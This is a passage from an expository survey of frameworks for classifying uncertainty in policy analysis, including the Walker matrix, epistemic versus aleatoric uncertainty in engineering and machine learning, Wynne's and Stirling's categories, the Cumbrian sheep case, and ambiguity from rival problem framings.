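Knowing the average exactly would reduce this only to 500 g. But a hospital planner who needs only the average faces an uncertainty of 100 g, all of which research could remove. The balance between the two natures of uncertainty therefore depends on the question being asked as well as on how much babies vary.

Walker and colleagues list four sources of variability: randomness in nature, individual behaviour, the dynamics of societies, and technological surprise. The last is an awkward fit because engineers can often find out whether a new design will work by building it, which makes the uncertainty look epistemic.

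### The matrix and a worked example

The matrix has a row for each location, three columns for the levels and two for the natures. It has no columns for determinism or total ignorance, presumably because determinism never occurs and nobody could fill in a column for total ignorance. Walker and colleagues suggest that analysts use the matrix when framing the problem, as a checklist during the analysis, and in peer review, since the original team may have overlooked something. They did not apply it to a case in their 2003 paper.

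Consider a town that wants to know how high a river level its dike must withstand in 2050. Its council asks for the level that the river has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding that year. A hydrologist has 80 years of measured peak flows. Her model turns rainfall into river flow and flow into depth. She might fill in the matrix like this:

| Location | Statistical | Scenario | Recognised ignorance | Epistemic | Variability |
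|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | | Study the town alone or the whole river | | Study area | |
| Model structure | | Two ways to calculate how a flood spreads | How an extreme flood reshapes the river bed | Both | |
| Inputs | Yearly peak flow in today's climate | Change in rainfall by 2050 | | Both, in part | Both, in part |
| Parameters | Roughness of the river bed | | | Roughness | |
| Outcome | Spread within each scenario | Range across scenarios | Unknown effect of the reshaped bed | Part of the total | Part of the total |

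The study area is a matter of context because towns upstream may raise their own dikes. Flood water that now spreads over their fields would then reach this town. The hydrologist can describe a study with and without those dikes, but she can't use statistics to determine which boundary is right, so she classifies the uncertainty as scenario uncertainty. She enters it as epistemic because Walker and colleagues include ambiguities and subjective judgement in that category.

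The model structure has entries at two levels. Engineers have two plausible ways to calculate how a flood spreads, and she can run both. But nobody has measured this river in an extreme flood, which may dig out the bed and change the channel. She knows this could happen but does not know the mechanism well enough to build a good scenario.

Peak flow varies from year to year, and 80 measurements are enough to fit a distribution, so this input goes under statistical uncertainty and variability. It is also partly epistemic, because the fit is least reliable at the extremes. An 80-year record has only about an 8% chance (1 − 0.999⁸⁰) of including at least one 1-in-1,000 flood. The change in rainfall by 2050 depends on future emissions, which vary with what societies do, and on how strongly the climate responds, which researchers are still trying to find out. She can use several climate scenarios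 but has no agreed probabilities for them.

Roughness measures how much the bed slows the water. She calibrates it by comparing calculated levels with those measured in past floods, which gives her an error range. She treats this uncertainty as epistemic because more measurements would narrow the range.

One location can fill several cells of the matrix, as the inputs do in the table. Walker and colleagues suggest numbering the individual uncertainties when the cells become crowded.

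An entry's position in the matrix does not show how much it affects the result. In a wide, shallow river, depth is roughly proportional to (n × q)^0.6, where n is the roughness and q the flow per metre of width. At an expected depth of 6 m, raising the roughness from 0.030 to 0.035 adds about 0.6 m, and raising the flow by 20% adds about 0.7 m. The roughness is only a statistical uncertainty and the flow increase comes from a climate scenario, but they affect the water level at the dike almost equally. Walker and colleagues therefore recommend combining the matrix with sensitivity analysis and pedigree scores.

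The entries also change over time. If an extreme flood struck in 2031 and engineers measured the riverbed afterwards, they might move the question of how floods reshape it from recognised ignorance to scenario uncertainty. A treaty fixing the height of upstream dikes would remove some of the uncertainty about context.

### The 2010 revision and the numbered levels

The Walker matrix was meant to unify the terminology, but *Uncertainty Terminology* (Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues, 2011) points out that variants soon appeared. Some authors saw shortcomings in the matrix, and others wanted to adapt it to a particular field. The Dutch environmental assessment agency, for example, included its own version in its 2003 PBL guidance. *Classifying and communicating uncertainties in model-based policy analysis* (Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau, 2010) reviews the variants and combines them into a new framework.

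The revision kept location, level and nature. It added ambiguity as a third nature, for cases in which people hold different but equally valid views of what the problem is. It also redefined the levels by what an analyst can say about likelihood. The 2011 glossary has five levels, adapted from the revision:

| What the analyst can do | 2003 matrix | 2011 glossary | Walker's 2011 lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
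| Admit to being unsure, without measuring by how much | No separate level | Level 1, recognised uncertainty | Level 1 |
| List the possibilities and give probabilities | Statistical | Level 2, shallow | Level 2 |
| List the possibilities and rank them by likelihood | Scenario | Level 3, medium | Level 3 |
| List the possibilities but not rank them | Scenario | Level 4, deep | Level 3 |
| Not list the possibilities, only expect surprise | Recognised ignorance | Level 5, recognised ignorance | Level 4 |

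The main change splits the old scenario level in two. This is useful because ranking scenarios by likelihood provides information even without probabilities. Suppose the town considers a low dike and three rainfall scenarios that cover all the possibilities. Flood damage would be zero in the driest, €10 million in the middle one and €100 million in the wettest. If nobody can rank the scenarios, the expected damage could be anything up to €100 million. If climate scientists agree that the driest is the most likely and the wettest the least likely, the wettest can have a probability of at most one third. The expected damage then cannot exceed (0 + 10 + 100)/3, or about €37 million. The 2003 matrix puts both situations in the same cell.

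Walker (2011) matched a four-level scale of uncertainty to methods of analysis in his farewell lecture, *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*. At Level 1, an analyst can calculate the best policy and then vary the parameters a little to see whether the answer changes. At Level 2, the analyst can use probabilities, as Walker had done for New York's fire department in the early 1970s. From records of 1967 to 1969, his team predicted that under 0.5% of alarms from one street box in the Bronx would be fires in buildings, against almost 32% from another box three blocks away. In 1970 the first box had no building fires and the second had 25. The department began sending fewer fire companies to boxes like the first, so that enough remained nearby for a serious fire. Walker notes that this worked because the pattern of alarms was stable over those years.

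At Level 3, analysts look for a policy that does acceptably well in several scenarios, but they can't tell what share of the possible futures those scenarios cover. At Level 4, Walker thought people needed plans they could adapt as events unfolded. He gave the 2008 financial crisis as an example of a method that didn't match the level of uncertainty. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, told Congress he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works. In Walker's reading, Greenspan had used Level 2 methods on a Level 4 problem.

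Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had meanwhile defined deep uncertainty to include disagreement. In the current version, given in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders "do not know or cannot agree on" the right model, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. The 2003 matrix recorded the doubts of one team of analysts, whereas under RAND's definition two fully confident experts can produce deep uncertainty by contradicting each other.

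RAND's definition also includes values, as do the later scales. "Deep Uncertainty", an encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, applies five levels to the future world, the model, the outcomes and the weights stakeholders give those outcomes. In his lecture, Walker listed the weights among the 2003 paper's locations, although that paper had set aside the valuation of outcomes.

This makes the later scales more complete, but the label "deep uncertainty" less informative. The label applies when nobody knows how the river bed will behave, when two engineers disagree about it, and when the council and the farmers disagree about whose land to flood. More measurements might settle the first two cases but probably not the third. The level numbers also differ between scales. Level 4 in the glossary means that people can list the possibilities, while in the lecture it means that they know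 only that they do not know. Anyone who reports a level should therefore say which scale it comes from.

### A hard case for the two natures

The distinction between epistemic uncertainty and variability seems clear for coins and babies, but less clear for the river's flow on a particular day in 2050. A planner today would call that variability. EcoShape's *Visualising and managing uncertainties*, a guide for water projects, cites the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who showed in the 1960s that nobody can give even a rough weather forecast more than about two weeks ahead, because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow until they dominate the result.

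But the atmosphere follows physical laws, so one could argue that the flow is unpredictable only because nobody knows the present state of the air and sea in enough detail, which is a lack of knowledge. A forecaster working three days before the date will measure the rain and snow and treat most of the remaining uncertainty as epistemic, even though the river is the same and only the time and the available measurements differ.

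*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. It concludes that the distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is unambiguous only within a given model.

The choice of model affects how much uncertainty is classed as variability and how much as epistemic. Suppose half of all winters bring heavy snow and an average peak flow of 3,000 cubic metres per second, while the others average 2,000. Within each group the standard deviation is 400. A model that ignores snow will have a variability of √(400² + 500²) ≈ 640. A model that includes snow will have a variability of only 400, but its user has to find out how much snow will fall and how fast it will melt. *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision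 Making* reports the same pattern for earthquake hazard, where simpler models have more variability and less epistemic uncertainty than detailed ones.

Even a good description of variability rests on limited knowledge. For example, engineers estimate the wind loads on a building from historical records, and their models improve as the records get longer. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that such models of natural variation are therefore epistemic themselves.

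*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on engineering risk, probably offers the best response. It classes an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory (its word for variability) if she does not. The label therefore depends as much on her plans as on the world. Walker and colleagues had similarly conceded that drawing the line often remains a matter of convenience and judgement. If so, two experts who disagree about whether an uncertainty is reducible may simply have different deadlines or budgets in mind.

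### The same split in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers use the same pair of terms for the predictions of AI models, usually with the spelling "aleatoric". They often define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part and aleatoric uncertainty as the irreducible part, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, did in a widely used survey. They also try to measure the two parts. The standard formula is

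H(y) = E[H(y | θ)] + I(y; θ),

where y is the thing to predict and θ stands for the model's unknown parameters. H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is, which equals one bit for a fair coin. The first term on the right is the average unpredictability that would remain if someone knew the parameters, and researchers call it aleatoric. The second, the mutual information, is how much knowing the parameters would help with the prediction. They call that epistemic.

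Several recent papers have found that these definitions conflict. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, describe a system with only two plausible models left, one in which an event always happens and one in which it never does. By the formula, all of the uncertainty is epistemic and has the highest possible value, one bit, because the two models disagree completely. But other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many models remain plausible, so they would call it close to zero here. They would call it greatest if every probability between 0 and 1 were equally plausible, a case for which the formula gives only about 0.28 bits.

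Kirchhof and colleagues find similar trouble with aleatoric uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data she collects. One school calls this error aleatoric because more data cannot remove it, while another disagrees because a better model could. In the Walker matrix it would be an uncertainty about model structure, so some of this confusion may come from the lack of a separate dimension for location.

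Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which estimates of the two had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 across a wide range of methods. Scores this closely correlated can hardly identify different causes. With a chatbot, the label may also change during a conversation, since the uncertainty created by an ambiguous question looks irreducible until the chatbot asks the user what she meant. Kirchhof and colleagues would still keep the two terms for rough communication, provided that people say exactly what they mean by them.

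In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic", arguing that researchers have used them for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant three things that can all differ: the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data, and a model's estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after it had seen unlimited data.

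They start instead from a decision and a loss function, which states how bad each action would be in each possible case. Uncertainty is then the loss a person expects even after choosing the best action in light of her beliefs:

h(p) = minₐ E[loss(a, z)],

where p is her beliefs, a the action and z the unknown quantity. If the loss is the squared error of a forecast, h is the variance. With a logarithmic loss it is the entropy. The reducible part is the difference between h now and the h she can expect after collecting unlimited data by a stated method. They admit that nobody can usually calculate this last quantity, and advise researchers to estimate the effect of a limited amount of new data.

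Bickford Smith and colleagues build preferences into the measure of uncertainty, whereas Walker and colleagues had kept them out. Two people with identical beliefs can therefore face different amounts of uncertainty if their loss functions differ. For example, a council that minds equally whether its dike is too high or too low has a different loss function from one that worries only about flooding. Including preferences is sensible for one decision-maker, but in a dispute it could make a difference in values look like a difference in uncertainty, unless both sides publish their loss functions.

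*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proved that the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty is inconsistent with its usual definition as uncertainty that more data can reduce. In the proof, a hidden coin has landed heads or tails, and the task is to predict what an observer would see in region B, where the coin is visible. All the training data come from region A, where every observation is an unrelated coin flip. By the usual measure, the uncertainty is one bit and entirely epistemic. But no amount of data from region A will reduce it, so by the definition it is not epistemic at all, even though a single observation in region B would remove it.

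Young accepts the reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data or other, but points out that people then have to say which data. The paper therefore divides uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. The example is extreme because region B never appears in the training data, but rare cases are much the same. If one observation in 1,000 came from region B, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 1,000.

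These results are less of a problem for the Walker matrix than for the machine-learning measures, because an analyst can mark one uncertainty as both epistemic and variable without dividing it into two numbers that add up to a total. But the matrix has a single column for everything that research might reduce, so Young's point applies to it too. In the dike example, the roughness of the river bed and its behaviour in an extreme flood are both epistemic uncertainties. Another 80 years of ordinary river levels would reduce the uncertainty about roughness but might not reduce the uncertainty about an extreme flood, for which the town would need laboratory experiments or records from other rivers. The matrix entry would be more useful if the hydrologist also recorded which observations she expects to help.

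## Ignorance and indeterminacy

In the dike example, the hydrologist records only the gaps in her knowledge that she has noticed. Other scholars have asked why people fail to notice a gap, or notice it but don't investigate. Part of the answer is social, because institutions decide what to measure, whose knowledge to use and which questions are unacceptable. Typologies that start from these social causes are quite different from a scale that ranks uncertainty by depth.

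### Smithson's tree of ignorance

In a 1989 book, Michael Smithson classified uncertainty as one of the smaller branches of ignorance. *Understanding Uncertainty* (Bammer and Smithson, 2008) explains this taxonomy with examples. Its two main branches are error, which means distorted or incomplete knowledge, and irrelevance, which comes from ignoring something, deliberately or not.

| Branch | Kind | Meaning | Example |
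|---|---|---|---|
| Error: distortion | Confusion | Taking one thing for another | Mistaking cheese for soap |
| Error: distortion | Inaccuracy | Bias, or getting the degree wrong | Assuming that all swans are white |
| Error: incompleteness | Absence | Lacking a whole kind of information | Having no measurements from a region |
| Error: incompleteness | Uncertainty | Having partial information | The next toss of a coin |
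| Irrelevance | Untopicality | Treating a matter as off the subject | The price of toys in a debate on defence |
| Irrelevance | Taboo | Forbidding people to know or ask | Shameful episodes in a nation's past |
| Irrelevance | Undecidability | Being unable to call something true or false, or not needing to | A court's findings of fact, which serve its decision |

Smithson further divides uncertainty into probability, vagueness and ambiguity. "She lives near Sydney" is vague because "near" could mean three minutes away by car or three hours. "The food is hot" is ambiguous because "hot" could refer to temperature or spice. Smithson's ambiguity is therefore a narrower category than rival problem framings, which Kwakkel and colleagues later added to the Walker matrix.

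Bammer and Smithson connect the two main branches to how people respond to an anomaly. People can make room for it, if only by admitting that they do not understand it, or they can declare it irrelevant. A famous case is the loss of ozone over Antarctica, which a British team reported in 1985. Wynne (2019) recounts in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle* that NASA had more precise satellite data but missed the loss because its programmers had assumed that such large changes must be false readings. On this account, the programmers had declared the anomaly irrelevant in advance.

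The irrelevance branch makes the tree useful in a dispute because it can record that nobody was allowed to ask for a number. A pedigree score can't show this, although it can record that the evidence for a number is weak. Most exclusions are sensible, since no assessment can consider everything, but the tree provides no test for distinguishing them from those that are merely convenient.

### Wynne's four kinds

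Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, studied how regulators use scientific advice. Wynne (1992), in *Uncertainty and environmental learning*, distinguished four conditions:

- **Risk:** people know the possible harms and their probabilities.
- **Uncertainty:** they know the possible harms but not the probabilities.
- **Ignorance:** they do not know some of the important harms, so they do not know what to ask.
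- **Indeterminacy:** the outcome depends on conditions that nobody has fixed, such as how people will behave. Wynne also uses the word when people apply knowledge outside the conditions in which scientists obtained it, having forgotten what those conditions were.

By 2019 he had added ambiguity, which concerns what an issue means to the people involved.

Wynne's main example of ignorance is CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. When regulators first approved them, nobody knew that they would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning in 1974, so the ignorance ended earlier than his account implies. By 1985, only the location and severity of the ozone loss were surprising.

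Wynne also quotes an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001. A member of a British commission on biotechnology asked whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns" in genetically modified plants. The chair of the government's advisory committee on releasing such organisms asked which unknowns, and refused to add a warning to the committee's advice, saying that scientists could not proceed on "imaginings from some fevered brow".

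The chair had a point, because no laboratory can test for a harm that nobody has specified. Wynne replies that people can still identify conditions in which surprises are more likely, such as when companies hurry to sell products based on immature research. People can then slow down, keep alternative technologies available, and ask who needs the product. The first of the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, drawn from past failures to heed warnings, is likewise to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk. Such advice is reasonable, but it applies to almost every new technology and leaves open how much delay is enough.

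### Stirling's two questions

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, built on Wynne's categories but arranged them in a grid. As Stirling, in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, explains, a risk calculation needs both a set of possible outcomes and a probability for each. Either can be in doubt, which gives four combinations:

| | Outcomes clear and agreed | Outcomes unclear or disputed |
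|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities secure** | Risk: road accidents | Ambiguity: whether a known effect is a harm |
| **Probabilities not secure** | Uncertainty: a reactor meltdown | Ignorance: CFCs before 1974 |

The ambiguity cell covers cases where the probability of an outcome is secure but people disagree about how to interpret the outcome. Suppose a new herbicide is certain to kill nearly all the weeds in a field. A farmer and a birdwatcher agree on that probability, but the farmer counts the result as a benefit and the birdwatcher counts it as a loss of food for birds.

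Stirling gives nuclear safety as an example of uncertainty presented as risk. Regulators' models put the chance of a large radioactive release at less than one in a million per reactor per year. By his count, the actual rate has been higher than one in 4,000, with one meltdown at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

Four releases at that rate correspond to about 16,000 reactor-years of operation, for which the models would have predicted an average of only 0.016 releases. A single tsunami caused the Fukushima meltdowns, so it is fairer to count two accidents than four. But if the models were right, the chance of even two would have been only about 1 in 8,000. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, and the models probably left out something important.

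In the *Nature* article *Keep it complex*, Stirling compares 63 studies of what different energy technologies cost society through damage to health and the environment. Many gave a tiny uncertainty range or none, but their results differed by several orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A minister who read only one study would have seen a risk, but after reading all 63 would have seen uncertainty, or perhaps ambiguity if the studies counted different things as damage.

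Stirling stresses that uncertainty is a state of knowledge, not a condition of the world. The grid therefore classifies what somebody knows, and two experts may put the same reactor in different cells. In a dispute, the two sides could fill in the grid separately and compare results. But the right-hand column covers both outcomes nobody has thought of and outcomes people interpret differently, so the label "ignorance" can hide a disagreement. The grid also has no cell for indeterminacy.

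### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the open hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, where farmers graze sheep. *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne's study of what followed, is based on long interviews with the farmers. Scientists and politicians first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when the study appeared in 1992.

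The scientists had based their forecast on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot take it up. On clay, a lamb would eat contaminated grass once and then recover. But the fells have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so it kept passing from the soil to the grass to the lambs. Researchers had studied leaching and erosion in peat but not this chemical behaviour, and the mistake became clear only over the next two years. Some ecologists told Wynne's team afterwards that they had known all along and had warned the government. Wynne leaves open who knew what.

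Officials also advised farmers to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. But valley grass is scarce, and one farmer said the lambs would have turned it into a desert in days. Scientists then tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would protect the sheep. They fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

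The most bitter dispute was about the source of the caesium. The restricted area lay next to Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing site where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and many farmers suspected that the contamination was older than Chernobyl. Scientists replied that the caesium had a Chernobyl "fingerprint". Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so the ratio of 137 to 134 rises with age. It was about 2 to 1 in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about 10 to 1 in typical Sellafield material.

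Officials later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. If all the older caesium had a ratio of 10 to 1, an equal mixture would have a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. The method could therefore have revealed a mixture to anyone who considered the possibility, but the public argument was about which single source was to blame. The farmers were right to suspect an older source, but wrong if they thought none of the caesium came from Chernobyl.

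Wynne did not sort these failures into categories, but one can do it roughly as follows:

| Failure | Smithson | Wynne | Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying the clay model to peat | Confusion | Ignorance and indeterminacy | Ignorance |
| Advising farmers to use valley grass | Absence | Indeterminacy | Ignorance |
| Fencing the sheep despite the warning | Untopicality | Indeterminacy | Ignorance |
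| Having no measurements from the fell tops before 1986 | Absence, or taboo if officials avoided looking | Uncertainty | Uncertainty |
| Blaming Chernobyl for all the caesium | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Uncertainty |

Several entries depend on whose knowledge is being described. The farmers knew how much valley grass they had, so only the officials were ignorant of it. If the ecologists' account is right, someone in Britain also knew about caesium in peat, and the failure belongs under irrelevance. Wynne's interviews can't settle this, because they are better evidence of why the farmers lost trust than of what officials knew.

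Stirling's ambiguity doesn't appear in the table, but it arose in Norway after the same accident. *Risk and Uncertainty as a Research Ethics Challenge* (Strand and Oughton, 2009) reports that the Norwegian authorities raised the limit for radioactive caesium in reindeer meat from 600 to 6,000 becquerels per kilogram. The lower limit would have effectively ended reindeer meat production in Southern Sami communities. A carcass with 3,000 becquerels per kilogram became legal to sell, although its radioactivity had not changed. Better measurements could not have settled where to set the limit.

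### Whether ignorance lies on a scale

It is tempting to arrange risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy in order of depth. Spiegelhalter (2010), a statistician, gave both ignorance and indeterminacy a place in a numbered list of five levels. Wynne thinks that this misunderstands them. His argument runs roughly as follows, with the sheep as an illustration:

1. Scientists get precise answers by fixing some conditions and leaving other things out. The clay model was precise partly because it described one type of soil.
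2. The calculated uncertainty does not include what they left out, so there is ignorance beneath even a good estimate of risk.
3. The answer holds elsewhere only if the same conditions hold there. This often depends on what people do, such as where they graze their sheep, so there is indeterminacy too.
4. How much the omissions matter depends on what people stake on the answer. The clay model did the farmers no harm until the government relied on it.
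5. One piece of knowledge can therefore involve all four conditions at once, overlaid on each other, and no single point on a scale describes it.

A small calculation supports the second premise. Suppose a lamb loses half of its caesium every ten days. Its contamination after t days is

C(t) = E + (C₀ − E) × 2^(−t/10),

where C₀ is the starting level and E is the level that its present diet would sustain. Take a starting level of 4,000 and a legal limit of 1,000. On clean grass E is zero, and the lamb reaches the limit after 20 days, close to the three weeks that the scientists expected. If the grass sustains a level of 1,500, the lamb will never reach the limit. Measuring the ten-day figure more precisely would narrow the error bar on the forecast without bringing anyone closer to discovering this.

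Walker and colleagues, by contrast, place indeterminacy on their level axis. They do not cite Wynne, and they use the word differently, to mean ignorance that no research can remove. Wynne's indeterminacy comes partly from conditions that people create and may be able to change. The British government changed such conditions when it let hill farmers sell marked sheep to lowland farms, where the animals lost their caesium before slaughter. This worked without anyone needing to understand how caesium behaves in peat, although the hill farmers got very low prices.

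The two positions are closer than they look. An analyst could use a single Walker matrix to record the lamb's ten-day figure as statistical uncertainty and the soil's behaviour as recognised ignorance. Walker and colleagues also make most of Wynne's second premise when they warn against relying on statistical uncertainty alone. Wynne accepts that ignorance can be greater or smaller when he links it to the speed of commercial development. His argument therefore counts against treating the four conditions as steps on one scale, but each could still vary in degree.

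*To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?* (Norton, Brown and Mysiak, 2006) raises an objection that is harder for Walker and colleagues to answer. If uncertainty is a state of confidence, ignorance can't be its extreme form, because people can be completely confident and wrong. In June 1986 the scientists would have put their forecast near the certain end of the scale, while someone who knew about peat would have put it near total ignorance. Defining the level by what people know rather than how confident they feel could answer the objection, but the analysts who most need the scale would then be unable to place themselves on it.

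The ecological economists Malte Faber, Reiner Manstetten and John Proops separated whether people acknowledge a gap in their knowledge from whether research could fill it, two questions that the level axis combines. In closed ignorance, people are unaware of the gap or refuse to acknowledge it. In open ignorance they admit it, and only then can they ask the second question. The level axis puts total ignorance beyond even irreducible ignorance, which implies that unnoticed gaps are the hardest to fill. The sheep case is a counterexample, because the scientists overlooked the behaviour of caesium in peat although ordinary soil tests could have revealed it.

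A planner with forty doubts and a small budget needs to know which are the deepest. She can use the scale to rank them, but Wynne's view that there is ignorance beneath all of them doesn't help her choose. Opponents of any project can also cite unknown harms, and Wynne's four kinds offer little help in deciding when that is a good reason to stop. But an analyst who uses only the scale may describe a gap as deep when people nearby could fill it. For each entry under ignorance, she could also record who is unaware of the gap, who might already know the answer, and what it would cost to ask them.

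## Ambiguity from rival framings of a problem

Asking the neighbours can fill gaps in the experts' knowledge, but it helps less when the two groups disagree about what the problem is. Ambiguity means that different people frame the same problem in different, valid ways. Researchers in water management developed the idea, beginning with *Integrated management of natural resources* (Dewulf, Craps and colleagues, 2005). The paper observes that people who depend on the same resources may define the issue differently, as well as lack information about it.

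### Knowing too differently

In 2008 Marcela Brugnach, Art Dewulf and two colleagues turned this into a general account, in which uncertainty is a relation between a person, the other people involved and a problem. On this view, a river's flow is uncertain only to someone who wants to know it for some purpose, and other people may have different purposes. That person may be unsure what to do because they know too little, or because they and the others understand the problem too differently.

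In *Uncertainty of a third kind*, Dewulf (2012) compares ambiguity with the two natures of uncertainty in the Walker matrix. He locates variability in the world, incomplete knowledge in someone's mind, and ambiguity in a society. He defines a frame as a selective picture of an issue that mixes facts, interests, norms and values. People's frames can differ in which elements they include, which they focus on, and which they treat as the larger whole containing the others.

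Dewulf's example is the Guadiana river in Spain, where farmers and a wetland need the same water. Some people see the problem as insufficient supply and point out that agriculture needs water, that farmers have a right to pump it, and that transferring water to another province makes the shortage worse. Others see it as excessive consumption and point to the damage to the wetland, European Union policies that favour unsuitable crops, illegal pumping and weak law enforcement. Neither the transfer nor the crop policies appear in both accounts.

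The two sides could agree on the arithmetic. Suppose farms and the wetland need 500 million cubic metres of water a year and the basin provides 300 million. Both sides accept that the shortfall is 200 million, but one wants to increase supply and the other wants to reduce demand.

Ambiguity is easy to confuse with other conditions that might occur in the same basin:

| Condition | Example | What would help |
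|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | "Overuse" has no agreed threshold | Choosing a threshold |
| Missing data | Nobody has metered the illegal wells | Meters |
| Conflicting preferences | People agree that the question is how to share scarce water, but each wants more of it | A bargain or a vote |
| Ambiguity | People disagree about whether the question is how to find more water or how to use less | Agreeing on a question, or studying both |

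The line between differences in framing and differences in interests or values is blurred, because frames contain interests and values. A farmer may see the problem as a shortage of supply partly because he would lose his crop under the alternative. Stirling draws the line elsewhere. In his grid, if a farmer and a birdwatcher value the same dead weeds differently, that counts as ambiguity.

### Whether ambiguity deserves its own category

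The argument for a separate category has three premises:

1. More data need not reduce ambiguity.
2. Each frame can be sound on its own terms, so it would be a mistake to treat one of them as an error.
3. The remedies are dialogue or negotiation, not research.

The first premise is true but limited. Better meters might change the estimated shortfall in the Guadiana from 200 million to 220 million without settling whether to raise supply or cut demand. But frames also include factual claims. If measurements showed that the transfer to the other province took only a tiny share of the water, the people who blame supply would lose one of their arguments. Other kinds of uncertainty can also remain after more data is collected, as with the river bed in the dike example.

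The second premise depends on what "valid" means. Internal consistency is a weak test, since many conspiracy theories can pass it. The scientists who applied a clay model to the Cumbrian fells also had a coherent picture, but it was wrong. The premise is more plausible if a valid frame must also fit the established facts, as both accounts of the Guadiana might. Even then, the sides may disagree about which facts are established.

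The third premise is too narrow. *More is not always better* (Brugnach, Dewulf and colleagues, 2011) lists five ways of handling ambiguity: rational problem solving, persuasion, dialogical learning (in which people learn from each other's frames), negotiation and opposition. People also use rational problem solving and persuasion against ordinary ignorance and error, and opposition involves little dialogue.

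Discussing the question before paying for measurements is still good practical advice. Some evidence for it comes from JAKFISH, a project that invited stakeholders in four European fisheries to help frame the management problem and evaluate the scientific models. Röckmann, Ulrich and colleagues (2012) concluded in *The added value of participatory modelling in fisheries management* that framing the problem together was the crucial step and that modelling should not be the priority. Four case studies can't show how the same fisheries would have fared if modelling had come first, so this is moderate support at best.

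The Walker matrix already addresses framing under "context". Walker and colleagues include stakeholders' values and interests in that location, mention the accusation that experts frame problems to suit their own tools, and want analyses to include reasonable alternative framings. Dewulf himself relates ambiguity to context uncertainty.

But a location only identifies where a doubt arises, and the user also needs to know what would help with it. Walker and colleagues class ambiguities as epistemic, which implies that research may help. One of their diagrams shows ambiguity leading analysts to answer the wrong question, which assumes that there is a right one. The 2010 revision handles this better by making ambiguity a third nature of uncertainty. In the dike example, the hydrologist could keep the choice of study area under context and mark it as ambiguous, to show the council that more flow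 measurements won't settle it.

Neither version helps a team whose members all frame the problem in the same way, because they will leave the entry blank.

### Finding out what the frames are

Two ecologists may frame the same problem differently, so analysts who infer people's frames from their jobs can get them wrong. In *Mapping Uncertainties in Policy–Relevant Science*, Gillund (2010) used two methods that ask people directly. She applied Q-methodology to scientists' views on releasing genetically modified (GM) crops, and multicriteria mapping to possible feeds for farmed salmon.

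In Q-methodology, the researcher collects a wide range of statements about an issue and chooses a few dozen. Each participant sorts them on a grid from "most disagree" to "most agree", with a fixed number of places in each column. This forces her to show which statements matter most to her. The researcher then correlates people with each other, where an ordinary survey would correlate answers. For two sorts on the same symmetrical grid, the correlation is

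r = 1 − Σd² / (2Σx²),

where d is the difference between the positions that the two people gave a statement, and x is the value of each place on the grid, with zero in the middle.

In a small grid with nine places, valued −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, Σx² is 12. If the squared differences between two people's sorts add up to 6, their correlation is 1 − 6/24 = 0.75. If one person's sort is the exact reverse of the other's, the squared differences add up to 48 and the correlation is −1. Factor analysis then groups people with similar sorts, and the researcher interprets each group's typical sort as a shared perspective.

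In the GM study, Gillund and her colleagues interviewed 62 scientists and found two perspectives that together covered 92% of the sample. One group was moderately negative about GM crops and emphasised uncertainty and ignorance. The other was positive and saw no risks beyond those of conventional crops. The positive group included every scientist employed by the GM industry and no ecologists. The frames therefore seem to follow training and funding, though the correlation can't show whether scientists adopt a frame because of their job or choose a job that suits the frame they already hold. The method also can't detect a perspective that none of the statements express.

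Multicriteria mapping, which Stirling developed, starts from a decision. Each participant chooses her own criteria for judging a set of options, which the researcher may supply in part. She gives every option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion, explains her reasons, and weights the criteria by importance. The total for an option is

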